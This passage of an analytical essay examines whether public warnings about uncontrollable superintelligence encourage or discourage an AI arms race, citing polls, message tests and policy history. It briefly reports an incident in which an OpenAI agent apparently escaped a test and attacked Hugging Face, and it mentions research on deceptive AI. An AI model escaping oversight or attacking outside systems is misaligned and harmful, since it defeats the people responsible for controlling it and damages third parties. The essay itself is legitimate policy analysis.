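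Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, avoided that problem by asking the same questions before and after Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

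The jump looks bigger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed most, with 60% raising their estimate and nobody lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

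The people in the room had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Some may have felt they ought to be more worried after an hour with the speaker. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, Kestin put objections to him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13, so nobody can say which argument changed people's minds. The survey also had no question about racing. Someone whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% may have decided that nobody should build superintelligence, or that a government project should replace reckless companies.

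### Warnings that make people act

Campaigners often care more about what people will do than about what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes, showed participants four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

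Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People become defensive when reminded of death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember things better when they can relate them to their own lives. The researchers suspect that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch the public's attention, but that most people would then dismiss it.

Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages against one another, so a message could come last and still move people. A bigger gap for the uncontrollability message is that they didn't ask what people would demand once they had decided to act. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people, which they attribute to a concern with security. A voter moved by such a message might ask his representative for either a treaty or a bigger defence budget.

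The consultancy Engagious came closer to hearing such reactions in July and August 2026. It played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials as they listened to show what they thought. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

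Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The script also combined warnings about loss of control with warnings about people using AI to dominate others, and it asked for stronger export controls on chips. Some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They understood the danger and wanted their rival to hold back too, as a player in a stag hunt would.

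Support for regulation is also a poor measure of a campaign's success, because in the first round people supported all six policies that Engagious tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A person who wants companies to have a "kill switch" may never have considered that a superintelligence could stop anyone from using it.

### Warnings tested on racing

The experiment that comes nearest to the right question is an old one. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey of American opinion on AI in 2019, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* is the chapter that covers the arms race. Everyone in the experiment first read that America and China were starting to invest billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

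- America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, according to a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. They also asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Only the article that quoted Musk made much difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

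Support for cooperating with China and support for outspending it were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. A campaigner who asked only about cooperation would therefore have learned almost nothing about support for racing. People who read the Musk article were more likely to treat the policies as alternatives, so the article may have worked by making them notice that they had to choose.

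This result is encouraging for people who think a warning can reduce support for a race, but it doesn't test the uncontrollability message, because the danger in the articles was a war between countries that controlled their weapons. The Hawking article warned of the same war and had little effect, so the result may depend on who was speaking or on some detail of the wording. The article that favoured racing also had little effect, perhaps because everyone had already read that a race was beginning. Few participants can have thought much about superintelligence, since they answered years before ChatGPT appeared.

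Two recent experiments asked about superintelligence but had only 39 and 40 participants, all American. In one, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and most concluded that they would trust nobody. In the other, participants imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after a breakthrough in AI. Neither exercise significantly changed their attitudes to international cooperation.

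On some questions, people's answers were already so cooperative that they had little room to rise. For example, average agreement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI was above 6 out of 7. One reader objected that most people would probably say that about anything. Agreeing with such a statement commits people to nothing, and it may predict little about what they would decide. In the imaginary crisis, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the attack, although their attitudes to cooperation were statistically indistinguishable. A good question about racing should therefore ask people to make a decision, preferably one involving a rival.

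### An experiment to compare the messages

None of these researchers gave one group a warning about losing control and another a warning about strategic advantage, and then asked both whether their country should race. An experiment that did so would put the advice to a direct test. All the warnings could open with the same sentence, such as "Within a decade, companies could build AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every field", and then differ as follows:

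| Group | What people read next |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whoever builds it first would probably lose control of it. The country that built it would be in as much danger as its rivals. |
| Strategic advantage | Whoever builds it first could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. That country could dominate everyone else for good. |
| Unexplained danger | Many experts think it would be extremely dangerous. It could cause a catastrophe worse than any in history. |
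| No warning | A passage of the same length about something other than AI |

The test includes a warning about unexplained danger because Karnofsky thinks a vague warning also makes AI sound powerful. The last group, which gets no warning, shows what the others would have thought without one. Without that group, a researcher might find that the message about control leads to less support for racing than the message about advantage, but miss that both increase it. All the warnings should come from the same speaker, or from none, to avoid the uncertainty about Musk and Hawking.

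Participants also need to know what superintelligence is, especially now that the American government uses the word for all AI. Before starting its experiments on how to talk about AI, the nonprofit FrameWorks Institute ran a pilot survey to learn how ordinary people define it (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). A careless definition could spoil the comparison. For example, Bryson Gillette told people that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and plan a military campaign, which is a fair description but tells every participant about the power before any warning begins.

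After reading, people would answer these questions in this order:

1. In your own words, what would happen to a country that built superintelligence first?
2. If China agreed not to build superintelligence, and inspectors could check, should the United States build it?
3. If China refused to agree, should the United States build it?
4. How worried are you about superintelligence?

The open question comes first so that the other questions don't influence the answer. It is also the most direct check on what people heard. Researchers who don't know which passage a person read should sort the replies by whether the builder rules, loses control or has some other outcome. Some people could take "losing control" to mean something unexpected, such as companies and employers using AI on them without asking.

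The questions about China match the two columns of the payoff table in the August 2026 post, where the rival either holds back or builds. People who would build even if China held back want the prize, while people who would build only if China built may only want to avoid losing, and a treaty could satisfy them. If the message about control works as its supporters hope, it should mainly shrink the first group. It may do much less to the second, because racing is still the better choice in the post's model when the rival is certain to build.

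The experiment would be better if it also measured what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people to change their views, sign real petitions or give money to charity. They found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Reading a paragraph is different from talking to a chatbot, but this result is a good reason not to rely on stated opinions. At the end of the experiment, the researchers could offer participants two real letters to their representative and let them send one or neither. One letter would ask for an agreement with China to hold back, and the other for a faster American programme.

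The researchers should then ask everyone the same questions again about a month later, without repeating the message. People may remember the claim that AI will be powerful longer than the explanation of why a builder would lose control. If so, the message about control could look successful on the day but have much the same effect as the message about advantage a month later.

### How many people it would take

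Small experiments can easily miss effects that matter. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if a difference of a given size is real, they have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a yes-or-no question, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who say yes and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If about half of people would say yes, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 390 people per group. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,570, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

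| Difference to detect, starting from 50% | People per group | Four groups | Four groups at the start, if 70% return after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 1,560 | about 2,230 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 6,280 | about 8,970 |

A 5-point rise in support for racing would mean many more people who want to race if the campaign reached millions of voters. The bigger sample also lets researchers learn something from a result that isn't statistically significant. If the message about control has no effect on support for racing, 1,570 people per group give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 5 points or more, whereas an experiment with a few dozen people would rule out very little.

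With about 20 people in each group, as in the two small experiments on superintelligence, researchers can expect to detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations. If the standard deviation on a seven-point question is 1, that is nearly a whole point, and an average that starts above 6 has less than a point left to rise. Those experiments could have detected a large effect of an exercise on people's views, but would probably have missed a modest one.

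Researchers who compare every message with every other on every question will find some differences by chance, so they should say in advance which comparison matters most. The obvious choice is to compare how people respond to the warning about losing control and the warning about strategic advantage when asked whether to build AI while China holds back.

### Testing officials

An experiment on voters may not predict how the officials who worried Karnofsky would react. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other respondents, and many officials have similar backgrounds.

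Researchers can run large experiments on politicians. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed each of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators one of six versions of a message, assigned at random (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some versions told a story, for example about growing competition with China or about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those who received only basic information about the organization that sent the message. Stories about competition did no better than stories about ethics, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that politicians respond only to talk of rivals.

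But legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on a link or signed up for or attended an online seminar. A legislator who clicked on the story about China may have wanted to ease the competition or to win it. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the warnings about control and advantage, then send a short questionnaire. If a tenth of the legislators answered, there would be about 365 in each of two groups, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 points. With four groups of about 180, researchers could detect only differences of 15 points or more, so it would be better to test only those two messages.

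*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Samples of that size could detect a difference of about 12 or 13 percentage points between two messages. However, about a quarter of the officials answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflicts or the chance of a great-power war, and 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so their answers to questions about racing China might be guesses made on the spot.

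National security officials are the hardest to recruit. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers with support from the Future of Life Institute (Tkeshelashvili 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). The institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of them expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence within a few years and superintelligence soon after. A sizable minority feared that humans would lose control of AI. These respondents already believe AI will be powerful, and a fair number believe it is dangerous, so it would be very useful to know what they think their country should do about it.

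If researchers split 111 such people between two messages, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points. They would probably learn more from long interviews. An interviewer could give each official one warning and ask for a three-line summary for the official's minister, ending with a recommendation. Two people who hadn't seen the warnings could then judge whether each summary described a danger or an opportunity for whoever builds the AI. Researchers couldn't tell from thirty interviews how common each reaction is, but they might find the sentence at which officials start thinking about how to build the AI first.

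Such a study could itself do harm, because half of the officials would read a warning that may encourage what it was meant to prevent, and they have more power to act on it than a random voter does. The researchers could explain the argument about loss of control to everyone afterwards, then question them again a month later to see whether the explanation had a lasting effect.

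## Whether any wording can stop audiences from hearing "power"

Until somebody runs such a study, people who disagree about careful wording have to argue from general reasoning and a few public cases. The case that wording can't help has four premises:

- Calling a technology dangerous implies that it is powerful.
- Listeners keep whichever part of a warning suits them.
- Other people repeat the warning without its qualifications.
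- Companies and governments advertise the prize whatever the warning says.

### The case that wording can't help

Karnofsky's remark that "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful" holds for missiles, but some dangerous things, such as gas leaks, appeal to nobody. People covet a danger only if they think they could direct it at somebody else, and the message that AI is uncontrollable contradicts that belief. But no wording can keep power out of this message entirely. Nobody could control a superintelligence because it would outthink everyone, so an audience that understands the warning will also understand that AI would be powerful. Wording can only affect who they think would hold that power.

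Listeners take what suits them from a phrase, even one that offers no prize. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a post in which Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. The term "AI safety" doesn't refer to strategic advantage, yet Bessent used it to argue for American leadership. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, treats even a call for restraint as a competitive move. It argues that China favours arms control for AI because America would obey the rules while China cheated, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles. Better wording won't persuade someone who believes this, because he doubts that China would comply and only inspections could reassure him.

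A short message changes less when people repeat it. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament almost word for word, according to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of research on the subject. The warning came from the one-sentence statement that ControlAI later used in its briefings, which had hardly any qualifications that could be dropped. The statement also didn't mention that the builders would lose control, so von der Leyen couldn't repeat that point. A speaker who wants others to repeat it has to put it in the sentence they are most likely to quote.

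The premise about advertising is the hardest to answer. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the government's AI Action Plan, according to Transformer. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how the leading laboratories first promised benefits for all humanity and then, over about two years, turned to rivalry with China. Werner thinks this works because hardly anything else gets both American parties to support government spending. The government now advertises too. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it."

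An official who has heard companies describe the prize many times won't forget it because one speaker avoids the phrase "decisive advantage". That weakens the advice to avoid such vocabulary, but it strengthens the advice to stress loss of control, because few of those companies have told him that he couldn't keep the prize.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a stronger argument in 2024, which doesn't depend on anyone mishearing or misquoting a warning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the blog post from August 2026, quotes the passage at length. In outline, it goes like this:

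1. Governments will take the danger of AI seriously only when they believe that it will soon be extremely capable.
2. Governments that believe this will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake, and that a country a few months behind might never catch up.
3. Each will then be tempted to break any treaty, and will fear that the other is about to break it.
4. A treaty is therefore very unstable, at least while the race is close.

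Aschenbrenner adds that climate treaties have dealt with a much easier problem, and suggests that they haven't gone well. If he is right, a warning that fully convinces its audience will also advertise the prize, however carefully the speaker words it.

The step from great capability to dominance is the weak point, because it holds only while a government expects to keep control. A government that expected any builder to lose control would see no dominance to win, and would expect a rival a few months ahead to simply lose control first. The chapter summaries of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* call controlling much smarter systems "an unsolved technical problem" and say that failure could easily be catastrophic. But they also call the problem solvable, and Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a year or two would leave a reasonable margin for safety.

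Aschenbrenner heard the whole warning and disagreed with part of it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks his forecasts against events, Dubach points out that Aschenbrenner's plan for the government to take over the leading laboratories depends on AI remaining controllable. Dubach thinks research on deceptive behaviour in AI has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. A speaker who wants to change the mind of someone like Aschenbrenner needs evidence that control would fail, which rewording can't supply.

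The fear of being left behind also has less effect than Aschenbrenner supposes. In the August 2026 post, how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't change the tipping point for mutual restraint, though it does change how much each side has to trust the other. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of losing control, where losing the race was only as bad as winning was good, a country had to be 44% confident that its rival would hold back. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, it has to be 80% confident. A speaker who dwells on what a rival might do with superintelligence can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if he never mentions any gain for his own country.

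The comparison with climate treaties assumes that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, which is the disputed point Aschenbrenner needs to prove. Climate policy is one because a country usually profits from burning cheap coal whatever other countries do. His worry about cheating is more serious, because a government that trusts its rival's intentions today might still fear a secret project next year. But that fear is a reason to design better inspections, and it would remain even if everybody described the danger perfectly.

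Officials can believe that AI is enormously powerful and mostly want to sell it, so governments may not reach the conclusion Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach notes that commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner had forecast.

### The case that wording can help

Karnofsky thinks that telling people AI could harm its own makers has "very different implications" from telling them that it is powerful or dangerous in general. He also points out in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* that the idea is common in fiction, from HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*. Audiences follow these stories easily, and few people come away wanting to own such a machine. That suggests the message isn't too subtle for the public, although people balk when it sounds like science fiction.

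For officials, Karnofsky recommends *Killer Apps* and *Technology Roulette*, two essays written to persuade policymakers that "superiority is not synonymous with security". A general can accept this and still believe that AI will make his forces superior, as long as he doubts that it will make them safer. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in Transformer, have another good answer for officials who ask whether America or China is winning the AI race: "artificial intelligence is winning". Officials can easily repeat this answer to colleagues, and it doesn't present AI as a prize for either country.

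Bad wording can do harm. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that America is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people arguing for safety measures in China. One remark is thin evidence, and a government's official plan carries more weight than a campaigner's speech. Still, the remark suggests that a single line can weaken advocates of caution in another country.

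Campaigners' own reports are encouraging but don't show whether audiences still hear "power". ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British lawmakers to sign a statement about extinction, and members of Congress have told MIRI that its book helped them. Neither organization has published figures on how many of these politicians also want their country to build superintelligence first.

Wang's change of tone is more striking because he had been one of the race's loudest promoters. Giella reports that by November 2026 he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people in every field. There is no evidence that careful phrasing persuaded him. He works at a company that builds these systems, and he may have changed his mind because of what he saw there. He still works there, so his example shows that someone who wanted to win can come to accept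 the claim about control without stopping.

### The case for silence

If warnings keep tempting people to seek power, perhaps the safest course is to give none. Karnofsky admits the appeal of sharing messages only with people one knows well or trusts to take in the details. He also mentions the argument that attempts to raise awareness have done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI.

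Some evidence supports that argument. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and later started an AI company. The researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, according to Transformer. In both cases, people who took the danger seriously added another competitor to the race. A clearer explanation would probably not have stopped them, because they hadn't missed half of the warning, as the friend in Karnofsky's story did. Silence might not have stopped them either. Anthropic's founders already knew what AI could do because they had watched OpenAI's models improve from the inside.

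Karnofsky answers that a world without warnings might have more time but hardly anyone working on the risks, which he thinks would be worse. Nobody can test this claim, and whether it's true depends on what those people achieve. Someone as pessimistic about technical research as MIRI might prefer the extra years to the extra researchers. MIRI doesn't draw that conclusion, because it now hopes for a treaty, and governments won't negotiate one about a danger they have never heard of.

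His answer also compares having many warnings with having none, but no speaker faces that choice. Someone deciding whether to brief a particular general can assume that the research community will exist either way. The speaker has to ask what this general already believes, and whether there will be time to explain why the builder would lose control. A speaker can consistently think that warnings have done good overall and still turn down that meeting.

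Silence would also have had to begin very early. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Warnings about superintelligence didn't cause that plan, and silence wouldn't have hidden it.

### The charge of marketing

Some critics hear warnings about uncontrollable machines as advertising for the companies that sell them, because a product that might overpower humanity must be very impressive. Bareis and colleagues write that Musk, Sam Altman and other influential figures in Silicon Valley help spread alarmist claims about AI's abilities, which bring them attention, political power and venture capital. They cite critics, including Gebru and Torres, who consider the idea of AI beyond human control unfounded or a political manoeuvre by people who want to speed up technology. They also quote Brock on "wishful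 worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have".

An audience that accepts this charge may dismiss the danger as hype but keep the impression that AI is powerful, since even an exaggerated warning describes it that way. An investor who thinks this way has no reason to hold back from investing in it.

Bareis and colleagues base their criticism on 81 peer-reviewed papers, in which they found many bold claims with little support and many descriptions of AI in human terms. Their complaint about those papers is fair, but they searched in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where, as they acknowledge, most of this debate takes place. Their review therefore offers little evidence about the arguments of MIRI or Aguirre, and it predates the break-ins of 2026.

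They also give part of the reply, noting that well-regarded scientists such as Hinton and Bengio signed the warnings. Neither of them runs a company that sells these models. The companies' documented sales pitches also mostly don't rely on loss of control. In 2017, according to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". That pitch was about competition with China. Loss of control would have been an odd selling point for an intelligence agency, which wants systems that follow instructions.

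The fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, also fits the marketing theory badly. Bareis and colleagues describe the bill as framed in alarmist terms of existential risk. If such language helped the industry, its investors should have welcomed the bill, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against it, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Bareis and colleagues list Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, among the people whose political ties have helped to spread concern about existential risk, though he has written that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese dominance.

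The suspicion is still reasonable when the person giving the warning profits from AI. Amodei and Musk warn of disaster while their companies build more capable models, and Karnofsky himself went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Listeners can't see their motives, so a speaker can best answer the suspicion by asking for something that would badly hurt the companies. MIRI does this when it asks governments to shut down the most advanced projects, a request nobody would make to advertise them. The head of an AI company who warns about loss of control and then asks for lighter rules, or for more data centres to beat China, can't answer the suspicion this way.

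### "Decisive strategic advantage" in Washington

Transformer traces how Bostrom's idea spread among American officials. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, policymakers around President Biden became interested in the linked beliefs that artificial general intelligence was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. They concluded that America had to keep China from developing it first, mainly by restricting China's supply of advanced chips.

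Some of the people and money involved came from the same circles as the warnings. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the chip controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy helped fund RAND and another influential think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This is probably the best-documented case of a concept from the study of catastrophe becoming a reason to compete.

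Different wording would probably not have prevented the race, because the race began before the idea became popular in Washington. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that regulation could make America fall behind Chinese companies. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. The main chip controls came a month before ChatGPT's release, so the beliefs that spread afterward can't have been their only cause.

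US officials also kept competing after they stopped believing in a sudden leap to general AI, the assumption that had made the prize decisive. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent general AI "a distraction", and his colleague David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology.

Different wording might have changed what else the Biden administration did while it competed with China. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with senior administration officials came back to China. If those officials had heard that the first owner of a powerful AI would probably lose control of it, and not only that it could provide a decisive advantage, they might have pressed harder for talks with Beijing. They might still have restricted chip exports, since someone who fears misaligned AI can also want fewer countries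 to be able to build it.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* isn't a neutral account, since it draws on a paper its author was co-writing, and one of the co-authors calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". But the author wasn't simply protecting friends, because the account also criticizes Open Philanthropy, which, under a new name, is Transformer's main funder.

### The conquistadors

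Davidson borrowed a comparison from Kokotajlo in which AI plays the conquistadors, but a country can also be given that part. An article published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, quotes a report that compares a country that alone had superintelligence with the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The article discusses whether superintelligence might give whoever has it first a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

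Different wording would plausibly have made some difference here, because the article repeated the sentence word for word. If the sentence had described the AI conquering every nation, including its owner's, it could not have illustrated a national advantage. But the article would still have included the "wonder weapon", and its author could have found another comparison or made the same argument without a vivid line.

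### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's name for all AI. Hours earlier, he had hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), called the new name an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". If so, the warnings may have helped bring about the order by giving Trump a reason to want a more attractive name.

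Warnings about AI probably had little to do with which name Trump chose for it. He wanted a complimentary one. Schwartz (2026), in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, reports that he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes intelligence fake, and had also suggested "supreme" and "superior". He then let his social media followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", both of which were compliments. "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Trump's order to use the name mentions no other consultation.

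If Bostrom and his readers had spent the past decade writing about "uncontrollable AI" instead, Trump would hardly have adopted the term. He might still have come up with "super" himself or taken it from technology companies, which also use it. He has defended the name by saying that "people are calling it that". Federal agencies would then have had an equally flattering name for AI, but people who warn about AI would have kept their own term.

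The main word in these warnings is currently one that a government also uses to promote a race. On its website, that government promises that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain wealth and security. Selling ordinary AI could bring most of those rewards, so an official thinking of this race may not see why a warning about uncontrollable AI concerns him.

Other politicians have resisted the change. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "super intelligence" for models that come close to deserving the term. Trump's science adviser has to draft a new definition for Congress, which could narrow the official meaning or write the broad one into law. A federal employee who hears that nobody could control a superintelligence may think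 of the chatbot he uses at work, which seems to do whatever he asks. A speaker can avoid this by describing the AI without using the word, as the columnist's rewritten paragraph does.
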